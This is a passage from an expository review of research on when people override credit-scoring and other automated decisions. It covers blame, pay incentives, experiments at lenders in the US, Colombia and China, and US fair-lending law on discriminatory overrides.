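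*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment that measured responsibility and punishment separately. When someone followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (37.8 points against 35.7), but they did not punish the person any less for following the human than for following the AI.

If people use machines to escape blame, they should be most willing to do so for unpleasant decisions. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 people in Germany, mostly young and highly educated, to imagine being an executive who had to predict how software engineers would perform. Some participants' predictions would decide which engineers got a promotion, and others' would decide which engineers lost their jobs. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave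 them to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

Only 23% of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Watching the algorithm perform had a larger effect. Only 15% of the participants who had first seen it make ten practice predictions chose it, compared with 30% of the others. This agrees with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues.

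The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate blame motive. The confidence interval for the odds of delegating a dismissal, compared with a promotion, runs from about 30% lower to more than twice as high. Maasland and Weißmüller also measured only whether people wanted to delegate, not how much blame anyone would have received.

Judges and personnel managers do different work from inspectors and loan officers, and public blame differs from an employer's sanctions. A survey respondent reads one dramatic story and gives a rating that has no consequences for the judge. An employer can withhold a bonus or dismiss someone, often on the basis of monthly figures that contain little information about individual cases. Legal responsibility for overseeing a machine is separate from both public blame and employer sanctions.

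*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a series of studies set in bank loan processing. Its 1,801 participants considered a two-member team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. The scenarios did not make clear which member was at fault. Participants held a person more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did this even when they had to imagine themselves as that person.

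Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a human, which makes the human seem like the one who could have acted differently. They did not preregister the studies, which used hypothetical mistakes.

These results suggest that a loan officer cannot count on blame shifting from him to the score. They don't show whether he would override more or less often, because Nyilasy and colleagues did not compare someone who followed the AI with someone who overruled it. If working with an AI raises *F* and *V* by the same proportion, the point at which he overrules does not change.

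*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two studies of automated driving that disagree on whether people blame humans more than machines. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

### Blame without control

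Blame can also fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. Its examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. Elish argues that people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

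Elish writes about accidents, but a verification operator could end up in a similar position. In the 10,000-board example, the log shows about five real defects that the operator dismissed. An investigator who looked only at those five would not see the 299 false alarms the operator had to check on the same run, or the limits that an engineer had set. The operator is partly responsible because he decided on each flag, but he did not control how many flags he received or how often they were false.

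### Paying loan officers by volume

Bonuses can distort decisions in the same way as blame. In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks cut the fixed salaries of about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division to 80% and added a bonus. The bonus depended on the amount they lent (half of the formula), the number of loans (a quarter) and how quickly they decided (a quarter). An officer lost eligibility for the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of his approvals unsatisfactory. The bank hoped that the officers would seek out new customers.

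The bank chose the officers by which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. This was not a random assignment, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004. Agarwal and Ben-David compared how each group's results changed from 2004 to 2005, using more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers. Their latest version reports these effects:

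| Measure | Effect of paying by volume |
|---|---|
| Number of loans | up about 31% |
| Average loan size | up about 15% |
| Default rate | up about 24% |
| Time to a decision | about 3 days shorter, from about 40 |
| Number of applications | no significant change |

The officers mostly approved more of the applications they already had. The paper's tests found no significant increase in new applications, although the abstract says the officers attracted them. Before statistical adjustment, the officers approved 59% of applications, compared with 44% to 51% in the comparison groups. They granted more than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of approvals, compared with about 3.5%. Within a year, 5.2% of their loans were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2%.

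The approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper. External credit scores had nearly twice as much weight in the decisions of officers paid by volume as in those of officers on a fixed salary. The officers' own risk ratings, which partly reflected interviews with the applicants, had about two-thirds less weight under volume pay, and that weight was no longer distinguishable from zero. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers paid by volume overlooked unfavourable soft information when an application looked good on paper.

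The refusals that the officers stopped making resemble high-side overrides, although the bank had no automatic approvals or refusals for officers to override. A lender that measured only how closely its staff followed the scores might have mistaken the change for an improvement. The quality review may have contributed to the change, since a reviewer can more easily fault an approval that looks bad on paper than one that should have worried the officer during the interview.

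The scores predicted defaults well on loans handled by officers on a fixed salary, but not on those handled by officers paid by volume. A more elaborate default model also lost predictive power under volume pay. It still worked for loans of the usual size, but failed for amounts outside the range in the historical data. A lender could easily blame the model for a problem that its own bonus scheme had caused.

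At the start of 2006, the bank's risk managers reported more defaults than expected, and management returned everyone to a fixed salary. By a rough calculation, 100 loans under the old pay would have produced about 4.2 defaults, and 131 loans under the new pay about 6.8. If the first 100 of those 131 were no worse than before, the additional 31 defaulted at a rate of about 8%, twice the usual rate. This probably overstates the risk of the additional borrowers, because larger loans also caused some of the new defaults.

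In an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, cited by Agarwal and Ben-David, loan officers at a bank in India also approved more applications when their pay rewarded volume, and the quality of the loans declined. Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, had already shown in theory that stronger competition for borrowers can lead banks to lower their standards and disregard soft information.

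### Overruling the machine to protect a job

Agarwal and Ben-David also found that officers with longer service approved more applications and larger loans, and suggest that these officers worried less about their careers. Career worries could also lead a worker to overrule a machine to show his employer that he is still needed. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, explains how this could happen even if everyone is rational.

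In his model, a worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur. The manager sees the worker's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the eventual outcome. Skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and unskilled workers predict worse, but only the worker knows whether he is skilled. The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled workers followed the algorithm.

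That arrangement can't last, because every override would show that the worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start to override the algorithm too. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm even though they know it is more likely to be right.

Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and unskilled workers 60%, and there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. If everyone did what was best for the firm, 85% of the predictions would be right. In the equilibrium of Weitzner's model, unskilled workers overrule the algorithm in about 55% of the cases where they disagree with it, and only about 27% of those overrides are right. Overall accuracy falls to about 79%, slightly lower than the algorithm alone would achieve.

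The workers in Weitzner's paper overrule the machine too often, while those in McLaughlin and Spiess's model do so too rarely. Which problem a firm has may depend on whether its managers treat overrides as breaches of procedure, in which case workers will tend to defer to the machine, or as signs of skill, which will tend to encourage overruling.

The evidence for the job-protection motive is indirect. Weitzner cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, but he accepts that some of those judges may simply have made mistakes. He also cites a finding that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations. This supports the idea that relying on a machine can damage a professional's reputation, though employers may not react as patients do. Weitzner notes that there is limited data on how workers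 use algorithms inside firms.

The model also assumes that the manager always learns the outcome. In lending, an unskilled officer who wanted to seem independent could refuse some applicants with good scores at little risk of exposure, because the manager wouldn't learn whether they would have repaid. A verification operator may find it harder to prove his worth through overrides. If he confirms every flag, the plant gains nothing from his check. If he dismisses nearly all of them, he strengthens the case for buying a second classifier to do his job.

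## What loan officers' overrides did to losses and profits

Blame and pay can push a loan officer toward or away from an override, but the override is likely to help the lender only if the officer has noticed something the model missed. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reproduces suppliers' notes on customers who bought on credit, including one that reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." A model trained on payment records would reflect the loss only after the customer started paying late, and by then the supplier might have shipped several more orders.

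A rumor is soft information, and so is much of what a loan officer learns on a visit. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes how an officer in Colombia might estimate a small restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Although the estimate is a number, it is still soft information because someone who wasn't in the restaurant can't easily check it.

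Credit models can also use soft information. The Colombian bank's credit score used qualitative ratings, such as how well organized a business seemed and how good its location was. Once an impression is recorded on the form, a model can learn from past loans how much weight to give it. The officer then has an advantage only in what the form doesn't record.

A factory operator who knows that a new supplier's parts are causing false alarms can ask an engineer to change the inspection setting for every later board, but a lender can't adjust its credit-scoring system to account for a rumor about one customer.

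### A slider for trade creditors

Suppliers who let customers pay later are lending to them, which economists call trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that collects monthly reports from suppliers on what each customer owes and how late the payments are. Credit2B feeds these reports and other data into a neural network that estimates whether a customer will pay on time. The supplier sees a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line, the most the customer should owe.

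On 30 November 2018, Credit2B randomly chose about half of 428 suppliers and added a slider to their screens. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and suppliers could move it toward "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had expertise or private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, as before. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

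Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model, although some needed a manager's approval. Before the experiment, the amounts that customers owed differed from the credit lines the model recommended by about 51% on average in both groups. The slider widened this gap by about 18 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, so it does not show what the model would have achieved alone.

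Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they moved credit from the safest customers toward customers with lower scores. Costello and colleagues then followed both groups' customers for two months. The table shows the changes for suppliers with the slider, relative to those without it:

| Customers | Late payments | Experian credit score |
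|---|---|---|
| All | 13% larger reduction | up 2.8 points |
| Private companies without social media accounts | 18% larger reduction | up 3.9 points |
| Private companies with social media accounts | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Customers with many suppliers | 25% increase (weak evidence) | no clear difference |

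The clearest gains came from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, which are hard for an outsider to assess. Costello and colleagues infer that credit models now draw on newer sources of information, so being small and private doesn't necessarily make a borrower hard for the model to assess.

Another possible explanation is that suppliers made little use of the slider for private companies with social media accounts. The slider widened the gap between lending and recommendation by 19 percentage points for private companies without accounts, but by only 7 points for those with them, and the 7-point increase could be due to chance. Little use of the slider would make the results for companies with accounts resemble the control group's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more overrides would have failed for these companies.

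Lenders competed for the customers with many suppliers. These customers' Credit2B score fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group, but changes in lending may feed into that score. Their separate Experian score fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that competition made overrides riskier rests mainly on the Credit2B score, a small increase in debts sent to collection agencies, and an only marginally significant effect on late payments.

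A supplier might accept slower payment on purpose, because it also profits from selling the goods. Costello and colleagues report that orders rose 68% more for suppliers with the slider, but this estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from about 4% to more than 200%. It also covers each supplier's whole business, so it doesn't show that the extra orders came from contested customers. If they did, a model trained only to predict late payment would count some profitable decisions as errors.

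Suppliers seem to have used what they knew about their customers. They had written a comment in the past year on 17.9% of the customers for whom they departed most from the model, compared with 6.2% of the rest. Suppliers who adjusted the same customer's credit line in the same month also differed widely, and the standard deviation of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment.

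Costello and colleagues take this spread as a sign that suppliers had private information, because suppliers correcting the model for a widely known fact should all have made similar changes. But suppliers with the same information would also disagree about a customer if they differed in caution or in how badly they wanted the next order, so the spread alone doesn't show that they had private information.

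The experiment's random assignment is a strength, but two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The researchers had not registered their customer groups in advance, though an automated search for the groups with the largest changes in lending found similar ones. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Loan officers and an AI model in China

Fewer late payments don't necessarily mean more profit. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimated the profit on small-business loans from a company in Zhejiang, China. The company's loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023, the company hired experienced officers to make the final decisions, partly because a new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how much extra the AI could charge risky borrowers.

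The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables about each applicant to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the decision and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them, so most of the approvals were low-side overrides. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score, and that warning seems to apply here. High-side overrides hardly mattered because officers rarely refused applicants whom the AI had approved.

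Officers also changed the terms, and the averages differ considerably:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (hypothetical) | 13,153 yuan |

On average, the officers raised profit by 0.209% of the amount borrowed, or about 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. But they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. Their contribution had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the worst losses were much larger than the best gains.

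### How the AI earned a hypothetical profit

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's recommendations would have earned. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half as high, they assume the borrower would have drawn half as much, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

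Under the AI's limit, however, the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 yuan. At the AI's higher interest rate, the hypothetical profit would then have doubled to 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender about 1% of the amount borrowed. Chen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that people borrow the same amount whatever their limit. In their data, borrowers with higher limits do draw more, but some may have received higher limits because they needed more money.

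The officers' advantage also depends on what else the lender could have done with its funds. They granted about 27% more credit than the AI recommended, but the estimated profit was only about 9% higher. The AI's hypothetical profit was 9.5% of the credit approved, while the officers' profit was 8.1%. If the lender could have lent the difference to other customers on similar terms, following the AI would have been more profitable. The profit formula also leaves out the officers' wages, including their pay for interviews that end in refusal.

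Defaults are harder to account for. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms as under the officer's. If the AI recommended refusal, they assume that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. But they calculate the repayments on that loan from the original borrower's record. Suppose an officer approves an applicant against the AI's advice, and the applicant stops paying. The calculation then assumes that the substitute borrower would have stopped paying too, so it shows no benefit from the AI's recognizing a bad risk, except where the AI would have lent less.

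The company counts a loan as in default if a payment is more than 10 days late. About 16% of the loans in the sample met this definition, but the company generally recovered the principal. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to China's lack of personal bankruptcy and partly to collection methods that can include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates. Lending more is usually profitable when a lender gets its money back from nearly everyone, but it could be expensive for a lender with less power to collect.

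Loan size seems to account for much of the officers' contribution. On its own, the difference between the officer's amount and the AI's explains about 37% of the variation. Loans the AI had rejected also appeared to benefit more from the officers' decisions than loans it had approved, but that advantage disappeared once Chen and colleagues allowed for the differences in amount, interest rate and term.

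The sample leaves out applications that both the AI and the officer rejected, because privacy rules prevent the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their estimate, since the officers changed nothing in those cases. That is a fair point about profit, but without those applications it is impossible to calculate how selective the officers were. They could have picked the roughly 11,260 low-side overrides in the sample from 12,000 applicants whom the AI had rejected, or from 50,000.

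A factory could avoid most of these difficulties by inspecting the same boards with and without an operator and then testing them all, but a lender can't make the same loan on two sets of terms.

### Which overrides went well

The assumptions make the average gain uncertain, but they matter less for finding the kinds of loan on which officers did relatively well or badly. Chen and colleagues compared the officers' contribution on loans with and without certain features, and allowed for differences between months, industries and officers. The last column is in percentage points of the amount borrowed:

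| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Comment discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentioned support from family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
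| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Employee handling the application worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
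| Officer approved the loan close to a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |

The officers' comments show what they learned in the interviews. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. The debt was in the records available to the AI, but the reason for it probably was not. Another officer wrote that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help with repayment. The FDIC calls overrides based on such grounds informational overrides, and on average the officers contributed more when they had such grounds.

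A home province shared by officer and borrower was associated with a loss about twice as large as the gain from any type of comment. Chen and colleagues suspect favoritism, such as lower interest rates for people from the same place. The company assigned applications at random, so officers could not choose to handle applicants from home. This makes the finding stronger evidence of cause and effect than the findings on comments, where officers chose what to write.

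A different conflict of interest can arise in the provinces, where employees help applicants complete their forms and some may leave out unfavorable facts to get a loan approved. Loan officers are supposed to visit these employees and check their work, but the most remote provinces are a long journey from headquarters. An honest officer can therefore make a bad override based on an employee's misleading information.

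The company also pressed officers to approve loans. The number of approvals was an important performance target, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind contributed less per loan. The overrides may have depended as much on the target as on the applicant, just as volume bonuses led American loan officers to overlook unfavorable soft information.

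Chen and colleagues interpret two of the features as signs of algorithm aversion. They reason that the AI should have its greatest advantage on borrowers with several loans, so an officer who still departs from its advice is relying on it too little. But an officer could handle complicated debts badly without distrusting algorithms. Requests for documents that the AI had already processed look more like distrust, though their link with lower profit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the features together.

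The company's officers had some of the self-confidence that psychologists have found in laboratory studies of algorithm aversion. One told the researchers that more than ten years of experience gave them better judgment than the model. Chen and colleagues mention that officers might also revise the AI's recommendations to show that the company still needs them.

The effects of fatigue were small. Chen and colleagues did not measure tiredness directly, but used the two busiest hours of approvals and the working time around public holidays as proxies. Officers may also have been hurried or distracted at those times. Whatever the cause, the same officer's overrides may be worth less at half past four than earlier in the afternoon.

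All twelve features, along with month, industry and officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. A lender could use the features to decide where to look for bad overrides, but not to predict whether a particular one would fail. The pattern also weakened when Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit wherever possible. The three features related to ties, distance and targets remained significant, as did two of the five related to soft information and one of the four related to aversion and fatigue.

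### Paying for quality as well as quantity

On 1 July 2024, the Chinese lender changed how it evaluated its officers. Until then they had received a fixed salary and a bonus, with no explicit measure of loan quality. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year:

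| Feature of the loan | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentioned support from family | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment discussed the business's prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Employee handling the application worked in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
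| Borrower had loans from other institutions | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

After the change, soft information became more valuable, and personal ties and distance did less harm. An officer who expects to be held responsible for defaults has a reason to question applicants from his own province more closely. But half of an officer's evaluation still depended on the number of approvals, and falling behind on them did more damage than before.

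Officers also did worse on borrowers with several loans and during the busiest hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on how well they decided, and that making decisions became more tiring. Someone who already believes he judges better than the model may overrule it more when he has a stronger incentive to judge well.

The bonus may not have caused all of these changes. The company had no comparison group that stayed on the old policy, and at about the same time it separated the lending department from the department that finds new customers. The study also left out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying. These were probably more common among later approvals, so the sample from the second half of the year may be unusual. The comparison shows which loans the officers handled relatively well under each policy, but it doesn't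 establish that the new policy raised profits overall.

### Machines in place of underwriters

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and automated underwriting as alternatives at a large American car lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. After introducing automated underwriting in 2013, the lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the machine or a human underwriter. About 140,000 of them became loans.

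Profit was 10.2% higher on the machine's loans than on the human underwriters', and the probability of default was 6.8% lower. The machine's loans also had annual interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. These results are per loan, and they don't show by themselves which method would earn more in total, because a lender that charges more may win fewer customers.

The machine's advantage was much larger for loans just below the lender's limit for high-risk borrowers, which was 125% of the car's value. Above that limit, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below it, they could offer a competitive rate and were more likely to win the customer from other lenders. Human underwriters made riskier loans there and charged less for them. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower and were about 28% more profitable.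 The underwriters may have made these loans knowing they were risky.

The machine's advantage was also larger on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues define as loans whose outcomes are hard to predict. One might have expected human discretion to help most with these loans, since an underwriter can consider details that a model does not use.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied how people use the information in a file. His data covered more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring algorithm, so its officers had no automated decisions to override. They received randomly assigned applications, could phone borrowers for more information, and mainly decided how much to lend.

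Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then tested it on others. He calculates that the lender's profit would have been at least 38% higher if it had given larger loans to borrowers with a higher predicted chance of repaying. The estimate is based on past loans, and the lender never tried the rule.

Liu then trained a separate model for each officer to imitate how that officer used the recorded data. In the model that predicted repayment, 147 variables were useful, but the officers relied on only 25 to 56. They also overreacted to striking figures, such as large negative values in a borrower's accounts. These values appeared for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who repaid, so the officers were right to treat them as a warning. But they gave borrowers with such values smaller loans than the risk justified.

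The recorded data could not explain some of each officer's decisions. Liu treats this unexplained part as a measure of soft information. It could also reflect moods and mistakes, but it strongly predicted how the loans turned out, so at least part of it was real knowledge. Striking figures in the accounts led officers to misjudge files, but also prompted them to gather more soft information.

### Giving a score to credit committees

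A lender can also add a score without using it to make or recommend decisions. Paravisini and Schoar tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans averaged less than $1,300. A committee at each branch considers the applications. It usually includes the loan officer who visited the borrower, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve or reject an application, send the officer back for more information, or refer the case to a regional manager. It rejects very few applications, so it mainly chooses the size and length of the loan.

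When a committee began discussing an application, a random procedure determined whether the committee received a credit score. Committees with a score spent more time on applications, reached a decision more often and referred half as many cases to regional managers. The average loan size and the default rate did not change. The bank gained mainly by settling difficult cases in the branch without involving a regional manager, whose base salary was four to eight times a loan officer's.

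To test whether the score helped by telling committees something new about the borrower, Paravisini and Schoar had some committees make a provisional decision first, knowing that everyone would see the score immediately afterward. These committees also reached more decisions than those without a score, and 75% of the increase came before they saw it, when they had no new information about the borrower. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that members worked harder because they would be embarrassed if the score showed they had passed an easy case to the boss.

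The committees took these provisional decisions seriously. After seeing the score, they never reversed a rejection and only once referred to the manager a case they had already decided. A score can therefore improve people's work even if it hardly changes their minds, and counting overrides would miss this benefit.

### Why the results are compatible

Jansen and colleagues found that a machine outperformed people, while Costello and colleagues found that people improved on a machine's decisions. Both findings can be true of the same lender. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 applications right and a loan officer working alone gets 850 right, so replacing the officer with the model would remove 50 errors.

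Now suppose that the officer can overrule the model and does so in 40 cases where he knows something that isn't in the file. If 28 of these overrides are right and 12 are wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 84. The officer is a worse judge than the model overall, but he improves its decisions because he leaves most of them alone. If he also overrides 100 other decisions on instinct and is right in 35 of them, he adds 30 errors, and the total rises to 114, which is 14 more than the model would have made without him.

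The three experiments tested different changes to how lenders make decisions. Jansen and colleagues compared a model alone with people making the decisions, which is useful to a lender thinking of replacing its underwriters. Paravisini and Schoar kept the committee in charge and gave it a score. Costello and colleagues kept the model and made it easier to overrule. Because Jansen and colleagues did not test overrides, their car-loan result does not make a case against them.

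The findings on difficult borrowers can also be reconciled, because the people in the two experiments may have had different amounts of information. In the car-loan experiment, the machine's advantage grew on loans that were hard to predict, while in the slider experiment, people helped most with the companies that were hardest to assess. A supplier who trades with an obscure company every month may know a great deal about it, whereas an underwriter with a thin file may have no more information than the machine and is less able to interpret it.

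An officer therefore needs information that the model lacks, not just a hard case, to have a good reason to override it. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast within a single company, where officers added more value after learning about a family's support and lost more on borrowers with several debts that the AI had already analyzed. The microloan experiments also fit this pattern, since evaluators beat the machine only when they had both a fuller file and the machine's explanations.

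## Unequal treatment and the legal duties around credit overrides

Loan officers can have a good reason for every exception they make and still treat applicants unequally, because they may look harder for reasons in some files than in others. The lender couldn't detect this from its profits. If the applicants who miss out on exceptions are mostly of one race or sex, the lender may be breaking the law, even if its score is fair and its cut-off is the same for everyone.

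### Twenty exceptions in one group and eight in the other

Suppose a lender has a cut-off score of 640, and 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B score just below it. If the lender followed the score, it would refuse all 200, but its officers approve 20 from group A and 8 from group B. Both groups faced the same cut-off, but the group A applicants were two and a half times as likely to get a loan.

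The gap looks much smaller in the refusals. The officers refused 80 people in group A and 92 in group B, so the refusal rate was 15% higher in group B. Compared with strict use of the score, eight people in group B are better off and nobody in the group is worse off. The officers gave out a benefit unevenly. High-side overrides do more direct harm, because they take away loans that the score would have granted.

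An examiner would want to rule out chance before calling the difference discriminatory. If the officers had picked the 28 applicants without regard to group, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for one branch, but a bank that ran the same check on 50 branches should expect about one such gap by chance alone.

The examiner would also need to know whether the applicants were in similar positions. For example, 40 people in group A and 16 in group B might have proved that they had paid off a debt still listed on their credit reports. If the officers approved half of these applicants in each group and nobody else, they would again have approved 20 and 8, even though applicants with the same evidence had the same chance of approval.

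The officers may have told group A that a letter from the old creditor would help and said nothing to group B, which would explain why so many more people in group A had the evidence. The OCC warns in *Fair Lending* (2023), its handbook for bank examiners, that unequal treatment is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. A bank may suggest solutions to some of them and not to others. It has no duty to offer such help, but if it does, it must offer it evenly. An examiner who compared only applicants with the same documents would miss this discrimination, so examiners also need notes of who received advice.

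In American law, disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats an applicant differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. According to the OCC, an examiner doesn't have to show prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others and the lender can't justify it by a business need. If the officers gave everyone the same advice and group B had fewer outdated debts to prove, there was no disparate treatment. The rule of granting exceptions only for written proof would still favor group A, and could raise a question of disparate impact.

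Repayment records would help little here. If the officers held group B to a higher standard, its eight borrowers might default less often than group A's twenty. But with only eight loans, a single default raises group B's default rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### The Deposit Guaranty case

In September 1999, the US Department of Justice sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank, a Mississippi bank, over its credit overrides and settled the case at the same time. The department described it in *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999) as the first case it had brought over discrimination in loan decisions that relied partly on a credit score.

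The Department of Justice's *Complaint* concerns home improvement loans between January 1995 and April 1998. From 1995 to 1997, the bank refused 8.9% of 5,513 applications from white people and 32.0% of 2,597 applications from Black people. These rates don't isolate the effect of overrides, because about a third of the applications had no credit score and the two groups may have differed in their finances. The complaint therefore compares similar applicants for scored loans. It alleges that Black applicants were at least three times as likely as white applicants to be refused, after allowing for the other factors in the bank's underwriting.

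The Department of Justice alleges in its *Settlement Agreement* that officers made high-side overrides more often, and low-side overrides less often, for Black applicants than for similar white applicants. Neither court document gives the number of overrides by race, so the public record doesn't show which kind did more harm.

The government put much of the blame on the bank's controls. Any branch loan officer could overrule the score. Officers applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly, and the bank did too little to monitor the officers. Under those conditions, even an honest officer would struggle to show why he had approved one applicant with 628 points and refused another.

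The bank denied the allegations and said there were legitimate reasons for the disparities. It settled without admitting anything, so no court tested the evidence. It paid $3 million, an average of $12,000 for each of an estimated 250 applicants. Its new owner had already removed branch officers' power to override.

Lee (2000), in *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress*, mentions another open investigation into similar overrides, for which the department had reviewed several hundred loan files. He also describes a suit against Associates National Bank, which allegedly demanded higher scores from credit card applicants who used its Spanish-language form. That suit concerned the score threshold. A separate cut-off for one group would appear in a lender's written settings, whereas examiners had to reconstruct the pattern at Deposit Guaranty from thousands of individual decisions.

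### What US regulators now expect

National banks had official guidance on this subject for almost three decades. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told managers to review tracking reports, including those on how overrides performed, and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had found.

The OCC withdrew that guidance on 17 April 2026, along with its main guidance on model risk, issued in 2011. The replacement, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the testing, monitoring and governance of models in general terms. The agency expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says it won't criticise a bank for not following it. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve made the same change for the banks it supervises.

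The OCC did not withdraw its *Retail Lending* handbook, which gives the formulas for override rates, and the fair-lending handbook still has an appendix on credit scoring and overrides. A bank that stopped tracking its overrides would now have less to fear from a model-risk examiner, but it would have little to offer in its defence against allegations like those Deposit Guaranty faced.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in all kinds of lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. In April 2026 the bureau removed from Regulation B the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, and declared that the Act doesn't recognise such claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July.

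Giving a white applicant an exception and refusing it to a similar Black applicant because of race, as the government alleged at Deposit Guaranty, is disparate treatment and remains illegal under the amendment. The amendment matters more for neutral override policies, such as the rule that exceptions require written proof. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. The amendment most affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

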